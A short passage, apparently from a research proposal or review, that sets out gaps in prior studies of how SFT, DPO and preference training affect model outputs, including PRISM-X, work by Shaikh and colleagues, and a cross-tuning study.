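No published study appears to have done all of this. *PRISM-X* includes a controlled comparison and real users, but it uses only one starting model and has no preference set that favours brevity. Shaikh and colleagues followed one model through SFT and DPO but didn't count explanations. The cross-tuning study uses a crossed design and multiple seeds but doesn't include preference training.
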